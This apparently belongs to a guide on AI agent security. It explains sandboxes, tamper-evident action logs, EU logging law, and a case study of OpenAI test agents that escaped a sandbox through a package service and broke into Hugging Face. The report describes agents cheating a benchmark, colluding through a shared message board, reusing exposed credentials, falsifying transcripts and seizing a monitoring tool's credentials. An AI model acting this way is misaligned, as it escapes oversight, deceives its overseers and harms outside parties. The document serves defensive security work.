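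Such rules take almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave them out. But they are text in a prompt, like Yue's order to her agent, and a model can fail to follow them.

### Whether a model can break a sound barrier

An agent's inclination to break out of a sandbox matters less if it has no way to do so. The most striking recent evidence on whether agents can find a way comes from attacks on a simulated company network. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in all 23 completed runs on AISI's hardest such network. The models' safeguards were disabled, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

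Unlike Siren's sandboxes, the network had no planted way in, so the models had to find their own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. AISI designed the network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security, but they all missed the setup error.

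A company network has many more machines and services to attack than a sandbox consisting of a small virtual machine with a single connection, so the result does not show how likely an agent is to escape such a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Still, it is no longer reasonable to assume that a model will miss a weakness just because finding it takes original research.

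### Strengthening and testing the barrier

Stronger isolation gives a capable agent fewer weaknesses to find. An owner can move an agent from an ordinary container to a virtual machine or a separate computer. With a second barrier around the first, as in Siren, one mistake is not enough to let the agent escape. The extra work is worthwhile for an agent that handles hostile text or performs security tests, but probably excessive for one that tidies a folder of photographs.

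Quick patching removes publicly known flaws, including those in the kernel, the virtual machine software and the network proxy. Haigh advises organizations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. AISI's simulated network lacked the latest patches because its software dated from before September 2026. Sandboxes created afresh for each task are easier to keep up to date than ordinary computers, because the owner can update the master copy and every new sandbox will include the fix. Patching cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported, such as the one OpenAI's models used to leave a test environment in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

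Regular testing can find some of the remaining problems. The most basic test is to try, from inside, everything the sandbox is supposed to forbid, such as opening a file on the host, contacting a site that is not on the allowlist, or reading a credential. Other tests measure whether an agent is able to escape by explicitly telling it to try. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 as the first benchmark to do this systematically for containers. Siren tests whether an agent is inclined to escape, and Anthropic now runs it on new Claude models before deployment.

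Owners need to repeat these tests when they change the model, even if the sandbox stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to take over one network, but both of its successors succeeded in every run they completed.

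## What action logs record and who reads them

Sandbox tests show how an agent behaves under test conditions. To learn what it does in ordinary use, its owner needs an action log, a record kept by the harness or the operating system of what the agent did, when and with whose authority. Three other records look similar but are less reliable:

- The chat transcript contains the messages between the user and the agent, and may leave out tool calls.
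- The model's stated reasoning is text that the model produces before it acts. It can help explain an action, but the action may not match it.
- The agent's own report is its closing message to the user. It can leave out a harmful action, as it did in many of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

An action log may include all three, provided that readers can tell what the model wrote from what the software ran.

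Eran Sandler, whose company makes a tool for controlling agents' commands, demonstrated the difference at an event run by the publisher O'Reilly by installing a simulated malicious package while an agent worked on a task. The agent reported success, but the tool's log listed an attempt to alter a skill, a blocked connection to an outside site, and reads of SSH keys and stored secrets.

### Who writes the record

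An agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit or delete a log on the same computer. A log that the agent writes itself is even less reliable. In the case Check Point described, an instruction hidden in web traffic led an agent to stop recording the intruders' activity.

Only a record made outside the agent's control is good evidence of what the agent did. The harness can send each log entry to another machine immediately after writing it, a proxy outside the sandbox can record requests as they pass, and the service that receives a request can keep its own log. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a company claiming "a person approves every external email" should say in advance which records would show whether the claim is true and who writes them.

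Some disputes require a more independent record than others. A company's harness log may be enough to show its own staff that an agent was hijacked. A customer suing the company has less reason to trust that log, because the company could have edited it. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a system of signed records, calls ordinary application logs "nearly worthless in a dispute" because they are incomplete, unsigned and easy to change.

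### A log entry for one calendar change

Suppose again that a user asks an agent to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday at 10. A useful log entry for the change might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Agent | Calendar assistant, instance 4471, with the versions of its harness and model |
| User | J. Martin |
| Plugin and version | Calendar connector 2.3.1, with the fingerprint of its files |
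| Tool | Update event |
| Arguments | Event 5520; start moved from Thursday 3 December, 14:00, to Friday 4 December, 10:00 |
| Source of the triggering text | J. Martin's message of 09:13:52; the agent had also read the event's description, written by an outsider |
| Rule or approval applied | Single-use token T-118, valid only for the times of event 5520 |
| Result | Accepted by the calendar service |
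| Shared reference | Request R-9032, which also appears in the calendar service's log |

An action's arguments are an essential part of the log, because "update event" alone could mean moving a meeting by a day or by a year. Yet Zhao found that a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, leaves arguments out of its seven minimum audit fields for agents. The draft requires logs to include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

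The source field is the hardest to fill in. A harness can record everything the model had read before a call, but usually cannot identify which sentence led to the call. Labels like CaMeL's help by showing where each argument came from.

The approval field in an action log should point to a record in another system. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat interface. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no matching grant. The confirmation shows only that the interface recorded an event under someone's account.

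A coding agent's log also needs to name the code change that the session produced. Without it, Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, the log is of little use to someone investigating faulty code. Their format records both the model requested and the model that ran.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash is the same kind of fingerprint that installers use to check plugins. The harness computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. The table uses invented four-character hashes, but real ones are much longer.

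| Entry | Hash computed from | Original hash | Hash after someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent finds the budget meeting | Entry 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Agent moves it to Friday at 10 | Entry 2 and the hash of entry 1 | b940 | 02fa |
| 3. Agent reads the list of guests | Entry 3 and the hash of entry 2 | 5d3b | e817 |
| 4. Agent sends them a notice | Entry 4 and the hash of entry 3 | 91a6 | 4c0d |

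Suppose someone changes entry 2 to record that the agent moved the meeting to Monday. If they leave the hashes unchanged, an auditor who recomputes the second one gets 02fa instead of b940. If they replace the second hash, the third no longer matches, and if they replace the third, the fourth no longer matches.

A forger who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all the later hashes and make the chain look consistent again, but it will end in 4c0d instead of 91a6. The auditor can detect this only if someone outside the forger's control kept the original final hash, known as a checkpoint.

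### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a chain's final hash, an auditor needs every later entry as well. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much quicker. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, it works like this:

1. The harness computes a hash of each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288.
3. It repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. Because 1,048,576 is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times, this takes 20 rounds.
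4. An outside party keeps the root.

To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the log's keeper gives the auditor the entry and 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. The auditor hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result matches the stored root, the entry was in the log when the harness computed that root.

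In a tree built from the four calendar entries, proving that entry 2 is in the log takes two hashes, the hash of entry 1 and the joint hash of entries 3 and 4. Doubling the size of a log adds one hash to each proof. With common 32-byte hashes, the proof for a million-entry log is 640 bytes, and the auditor does not have to see any other entry.

### False and missing entries

Neither method shows that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, similarly point out that a valid digital signature shows only who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since.

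In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The evidence is not enough to tell which, so Zhao would record the result as undecidable and name the missing record.

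Zhao also proves that a log written only by the party under examination can never establish that every action followed the rules. If an agent took a forbidden action without recording it, the log, its signatures and its checkpoints would be the same as if the agent had taken only the permitted actions it recorded, so no check of them could distinguish the two cases. But one genuine violation is enough to disprove the claim that every action followed the rules.

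A test that Zhao cites supports this. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small, but the result is unsurprising, since a hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones.

The remedy is to compare the agent's log with a second record. For example, the agent's log and the email gateway's log should list the same emails. This is straightforward when an outside service carries out the action, but harder when an agent reads a file on a laptop, because the operating system may be the only other source of a record. The comparison will still miss any action that bypasses both records.

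### Alerts, reversal, investigation and responsibility

A log can serve four purposes, which differ in who reads it and how soon.

| Use | Who or what reads the log | When | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alerts | Monitoring software, then a person who can stop the agent | Within seconds | Structured fields that software can check |
| Undoing actions | The user or an administrator | Before the change has further effects | The earlier state, or a pointer to a copy of it |
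| Investigation | Security staff or outside auditors | Days or months later | The whole sequence, including permitted actions |
| Assigning responsibility | Managers, regulators or courts | After the investigation | The user, the agent and the approval behind each action |

A log can prevent harm only if a person or program acts on it in time. Summer Yue could see her agent deleting her email but still had to run to her computer to stop it. *Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) proposes automatic alerts, for example when an agent that normally makes five calls an hour makes 500. Its target is to stop 95 percent of dangerous actions within two seconds of detection. This is not a measured result, and the two seconds do not include the time before detection.

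Another approach is to require a log before an action goes ahead. In Kainan and Hershman's design, the system that releases a company's software blocks any change whose log is missing or shows that a rule was broken. This suits code because there is a natural pause between writing and releasing it, whereas an email has no such pause unless the harness creates one. Kainan and Hershman do not report any results from using the design.

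Undoing a change requires a record of what was there before. The calendar entry above includes the old time, so anyone can restore it. If the agent had overwritten a document and the log contained only the file's hash, a reader could tell that the document had changed but would need a saved copy to restore it.

Investigators need a record of permitted actions as well as refused ones. With the EchoLeak flaw, the assistant had permission for every step, so a log of refusals would have shown nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses that an agent's log must allow readers to reconstruct a long chain of decisions and actions, not just one output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording what agents pass to one another when they work together and giving each running copy its own identifier. Otherwise, investigators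 may not be able to tell which of several identical agents made a mistake.

A log can show that someone's account approved a transfer, but not whether that person understood it, so even a complete log does not settle who is to blame. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore advises organizations to assign responsibility to particular roles before anything goes wrong.

### From a 2024 proposal to the AI Agent Index

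In *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues assessed activity logs as one of three ways to show where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The other two were identifiers that mark an action as an agent's and real-time monitoring, which can flag a problem without storing any record. They wanted both the companies that run agents and the services that agents use to keep logs, with more detail for riskier work. A company running an agent can follow its whole task, while a service can see the agent's effects on that service.

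Chan and colleagues also saw that this arrangement would miss agents that people run on their own machines. Two years later OpenClaw made such agents popular.

Three of those researchers, Carson Ezell, Noam Kolt and Kevin Wei, went on to help create the AI Agent Index, a public database of what developers disclose about their agents. In the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The latest edition, published in February 2026, examines 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reported:

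| What developers documented | Result |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions, with visible reasoning | 10 of 30 agents |
| Summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 of 30 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 of 30 |
| Safety, evaluation and impact fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |

For many business products, the researchers could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. These figures reflect what companies disclose, which may differ from what their products do, because the researchers relied on public material and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies gave substantive comments. A trace that a product shows its user may also fall well short of a tamper-evident log.

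The Index also shows why an outside service's log may be less useful than Chan and colleagues hoped. Six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a shop's records may not distinguish them from human customers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I.

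| Article | Who must comply | Main logging duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, the organization that uses the system | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

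Data-protection law can change the six-month minimum. Article 12 requires the recorded events to help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category, so the logging duties apply only to those that count as high-risk. The classification depends largely on the purpose for which the provider intends the system. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the high-risk areas in Annex III include employment, education, biometrics and access to services. An agent sold to rank job applicants would therefore probably be covered, while one that moves meetings ordinarily would not. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the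 Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on the classification, so a company cannot avoid the duties by having a person approve the agent's decisions.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no duties under Article 26. *Right to History* (2026) points out that no provider controls the log in such cases and argues that users should still be entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what an agent did on their machine.

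Logs that comply with the Act may still be poor evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability but does not prescribe a design. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or a second, independent record. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) says that a bare log could satisfy part of the recording duty but be too hard for a person to interpret when overseeing the system. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, but in September 2026 an international standard for AI logging was still a final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

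*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers deciding what to log start with a list of every external action the agent can take, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

### Privacy, secrets and volume

Detailed logs can expose the private lives of people who use agents, since a single agent might handle someone's mail, shopping and medical appointments. Chan and colleagues warned that companies or governments could use such records for surveillance, especially because a few companies run many people's agents. An employer could also use an assistant's log to watch its staff. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system, but notice does not prevent misuse of the log.

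Chan and colleagues respond that the amount of data should match the risk and that access to it should be restricted. A researcher might receive only totals, and an auditor might see entries without names. An investigator would have to justify a request for an identifiable record. Zhao proposes that the second record contain only what is needed to check the claim, so a mail gateway could keep an attachment's hash instead of the attachment. Merkle trees also let an auditor verify one entry without reading the rest.

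Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its hash chain, which seems to conflict with a person's right to have their data deleted. A common solution is to store personal details separately and put only their hash in the chain, so the company can delete the details and leave the chain intact. Someone could still guess short details, such as names, by hashing likely candidates, so the company should add a random value before hashing them and delete that value along with the details. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) still lists monitoring that preserves privacy as an open research question.

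Logs can also collect passwords and keys. Microsoft's repair agent quoted a customer's secret in its findings, and a harness that saved all tool output would have copied the secret into the log. A credential proxy reduces this risk because the agent never receives the real key. Software can remove other secrets before the harness writes and hashes the entry. Removing a secret later would break the hash chain, and copies might already exist elsewhere. Filters miss some secrets, so the log itself needs strict access limits.

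Action logs can also be too long for people to read in full. If 200 people in an office each make 50 requests a day, and each request leads to 100 tool calls, the log grows by a million entries a day. At 2 kilobytes each, a day's entries take up about 2 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. But a person who spent five seconds on each entry would need almost 1,400 hours to read them.

Logging only significant actions would reduce the number of entries, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but it could omit harmless-looking steps that an investigator needs later. Most organizations would do better to store the full sequence of actions for a limited time and have software select what people read, such as refused actions, large transfers and the first use of a new tool. Fixed rules can do much of the selection, and a language model can look for less obvious patterns. Because log entries may contain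 text from attackers, the model should have no tools and be unable to delete or alter the log.

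## The four safeguards in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the sandbox where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Detailed accounts from both companies show how much permissions, sandboxes and logs depend on one another. Plugin audits were not relevant because the incident involved no agent plugins.

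### A test that the agents tried to cheat

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions.

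OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the attacking agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this. Most of the agents already had a correct answer, so the intrusion could not raise their scores.

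The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to be connected to the test.

### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
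|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on an internal package service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and going online without permission |
| June 26 | Agents working on ExploitGym gain administrator access to the service |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
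| July 4 to 6 | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service; OpenAI discovers the administrator access and rebuilds the service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet through the rebuilt service |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts them off |
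| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads it to start shutting down the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

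Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, partly because different people saw them. One team saw agents exchanging messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the exchange or did not grasp its importance. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

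### Isolation

The sandbox blocked direct connections to the internet, and on July 9 OpenAI's network controls refused an agent that tried to make one. But the agents needed to install software packages, so the sandbox let them contact the package service, which had internet access. The agents got out through that service by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

The service also weakened the barriers between sandboxes. Many agents used the same copy of it, so one agent could leave information there for the others, such as a way it had found to reach the internet.

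OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the routes it knew about, but the rebuilt service still had internet access, and agents were back online less than two days after the rebuild. An offline store of packages, filled in advance, would have closed this exit even if its software was flawed, though agents would have had to do without any package left out. Giving each sandbox its own store would also have stopped agents from using the store to exchange messages.

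### Exposed credentials

Least privilege was missing at several points. According to OpenAI's technical report, many sandboxes shared one credential for the package service, which agents later used to gain administrator access. The 14 Hugging Face credentials, which an agent found in a public dataset, belonged to that company's users and all gave both read and write access.

The agents got in by uploading files, so read-only credentials would have blocked that route. Short-lived credentials would probably have expired before the agents found them. The agents might still have found another way in, given how many they tried.

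Once inside, the agents found an internal credential with far more access than it needed, which gave them administrator rights over several groups of servers. Someone had misconfigured it, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's fuller report by the IT company noze.

OpenAI had no control over how Hugging Face's users stored their credentials, and Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's sandbox, so each company was exposed to the other's weaknesses. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar remedies, including least privilege, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of accounts that software uses. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not the methods.

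### Logs and alerts

Both companies had logs and alerts, but people did not act on them in time. OpenAI's alert of June 27 was correct, and staff worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. They still advised against stopping the test. A more sensitive alarm would not have changed that decision, but a rule requiring staff to stop the test might have.

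The July 19 alert came six days after the intrusion ended and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI learned that the two were connected only after its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. But according to noze's summary, several security tools produced warnings during the attack, and nobody connected them or treated them as urgent enough. The main activity fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

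The logs were much more useful after the incident. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a freely available model, on its own machines. It advises other organizations to have such a model ready before an incident.

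The accuracy of OpenAI's records is also unresolved. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. The changes it noticed were small tests, though it could not rule out having missed others. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. These statements appear to conflict, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own. Hugging Face had a partial check on such tampering because it compared the agents' logs with records from its own platform.

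### Production safeguards switched off

When customers use OpenAI's models, classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity tasks, standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and in Codex a second model can review risky tool calls. None of these protections was active during the test. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement that it had left the classifiers off to measure the models' full capabilities. If left on, they would have blocked the test tasks.

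OpenAI later tested what the other protections would have done. With the harness and standing instructions that customers get, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

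Monitoring could have stayed on without spoiling the test, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions does not limit what the model can do. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

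That finding probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them using knowledge of the incident. And an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response, as it stood on August 26, covered more than the sandbox.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The package service offered a way out | OpenAI removed it from the research sandboxes and barred high-risk work from the internet, except through a restricted service that supplies stored pages |
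| One barrier protected too much | High-risk code must run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning during the test | Monitoring is now compulsory when OpenAI trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| An alert did not stop the test | Staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
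| Teams did not share what they knew | New rules are to state which teams respond, who may stop a run and who may restart it |
| Training had rewarded some forms of cheating | OpenAI is rewarding models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |

The 30-minute rule addresses the failure of June 27 most directly, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. At Hugging Face, the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from their first server to administrator access across several groups of servers. An hour's delay would have been short enough there, but a faster attack could finish before anyone decided whether to stop it.

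For that reason, OpenAI was also working on software to shut tests down automatically if nobody responds. It plans to use its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes regularly, since an unrelated change may open a gap in a sandbox that was previously secure. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while it checked the new safeguards.

### The dispute over the lesson

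The head of Coder, a company that sells environments for running agents, argued in TechRadar that the escape was a "red herring" and that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. The executive used public information and the seven-layer sandbox taxonomy to score OpenAI's network barrier at 2 out of 4, and its protection of credentials and control of actions at 0 or 1. The article also criticizes the slow alerts and calls for automatic kill switches.

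OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Training had sometimes rewarded the research model for exploiting flaws in its surroundings, and such attempts became more common as one training run went on. The company also blamed gaps in monitoring and weak handling of early warnings.

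The argument about the sandbox is convincing on how the agents escaped. Without a connection through the package service, they would have had to find another way out, however they had been trained. But it does not explain why so many tried to leave. METR found that over 90 percent of the agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack joined it, often after noting that it was outside their task. Others read the same messages and refused. Better training could have increased the number that refused, and a working barrier would have contained the rest.

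OpenAI's account also has a weakness. Agents had been getting online through the package service since May, during other work, so at least part of the problem was not rare. But OpenAI's technical report describes a rare combination of circumstances, including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why OpenAI had not faced charges under the main US computer-crime law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988.

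### Why layers must fail independently

Several imperfect safeguards can together provide strong protection, but only if they do not fail at the same time. Suppose a permission layer, a sandbox and a monitor each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, all three will miss a given harmful action with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose all three depend on one component, such as a shared server, and its failure disables them all 2 percent of the time. In the other 98 percent, they work as before. The chance that a harmful action gets through is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 percent, which is 21 times the 0.1 percent chance when the component is working. Adding another safeguard helps very little if it depends on the same component.

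| Safeguards, each missing 10 percent | Harmful actions that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 10 |
| Three that share a component | About 210 |
| Four that share the component | About 201 |
| Three that share the component, and a fourth that does not | About 21 |

In the OpenAI incident, the package service was a shared component that connected sandboxes OpenAI had meant to keep apart and gave them a common exit. A single decision can also undermine several safeguards at once. When OpenAI treated ExploitGym as a test of full capability, the agents ran without the classifiers, the usual standing instructions or the reviewing model.

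Real safeguards are rarely fully independent, and their miss rates are hard to measure. An attacker can also keep trying. At a miss rate of 0.1 percent, about 18 of 17,600 harmful actions would get through, and one may be enough for the attack to succeed.

OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. It also warns that agents may attack the controls. On July 19, agents that had broken into part of OpenAI's research systems obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool. A monitor is a better backup if an intruder who gets past the barrier it watches cannot obtain its credentials.

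### Two sets of recommendations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, published a brief on agent security in June 2026, a month before the intrusion. The brief groups safeguards by whether they are in the model, the system around it, the harness or the tools. It recommends combining fixed limits outside the model with classifiers that detect attacks, because classifiers will miss some attacks and relying only on fixed limits may make an agent less useful.

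The brief also makes developers responsible for training the model to resist attacks, the organizations that deploy agents responsible for restricting and monitoring them, and users responsible for deciding how much access to grant. Some developers offer directories of vetted tools, and companies can try other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data. People confirm high-stakes actions, although the brief says that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, too many for people to have approved each step by hand.

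A year earlier, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, reported on a workshop that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, held with the research organization RAND and Palo Alto Networks. They arranged their recommendations by what needs protection:

- the agent, against outside attackers
- the data and goals that a user entrusts to it
- other people's systems, against malicious agents

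The workshop report focuses more on what happens after a safeguard fails. It recommends that a compromised agent fall back to a known safe state, and that its owner be able to restore or discard it. It proposes a bill of materials listing each agent's components, which would help owners find agents with a faulty component. It also calls for activity records, which could include tamper-proof logs, and warns that logs an agent writes itself may not match what it did. METR's findings about altered transcripts support that warning.

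The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement is easier for a company to apply because each layer has someone who can change it. The arrangement by Nichols and colleagues fits the Hugging Face incident better in one respect, because it treats harm to outsiders as a separate category. However, they were considering agents built for attack, and they advised organizations that plan several years ahead to review that risk periodically. Thirteen months later, agents that nobody had directed to attack Hugging Face broke into it. Neither arrangement guarantees that the controls are independent, because a company could put a control in every layer and still run them all through one shared service.

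### What government guidance adds

Guidance from US agencies in 2026 is more specific about connections and access. In May, the National Security Agency published security advice on the Model Context Protocol, the standard for tool servers. Citing this advice, the Frontier Model Forum says the standard's controls protect users only if developers implement them carefully. A company therefore cannot assume a tool server is safe just because it follows the standard.

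OpenAI's shared credential for the package service would not have met NIST's October principles, under which each agent has its own identity. Separate credentials would have let the company trace suspicious requests to particular agents and cut those agents off without disrupting the others. But the principles deal with identity and access, so following them would not have fixed the unknown flaws in the package service, and closing that way out required a change to the sandbox.
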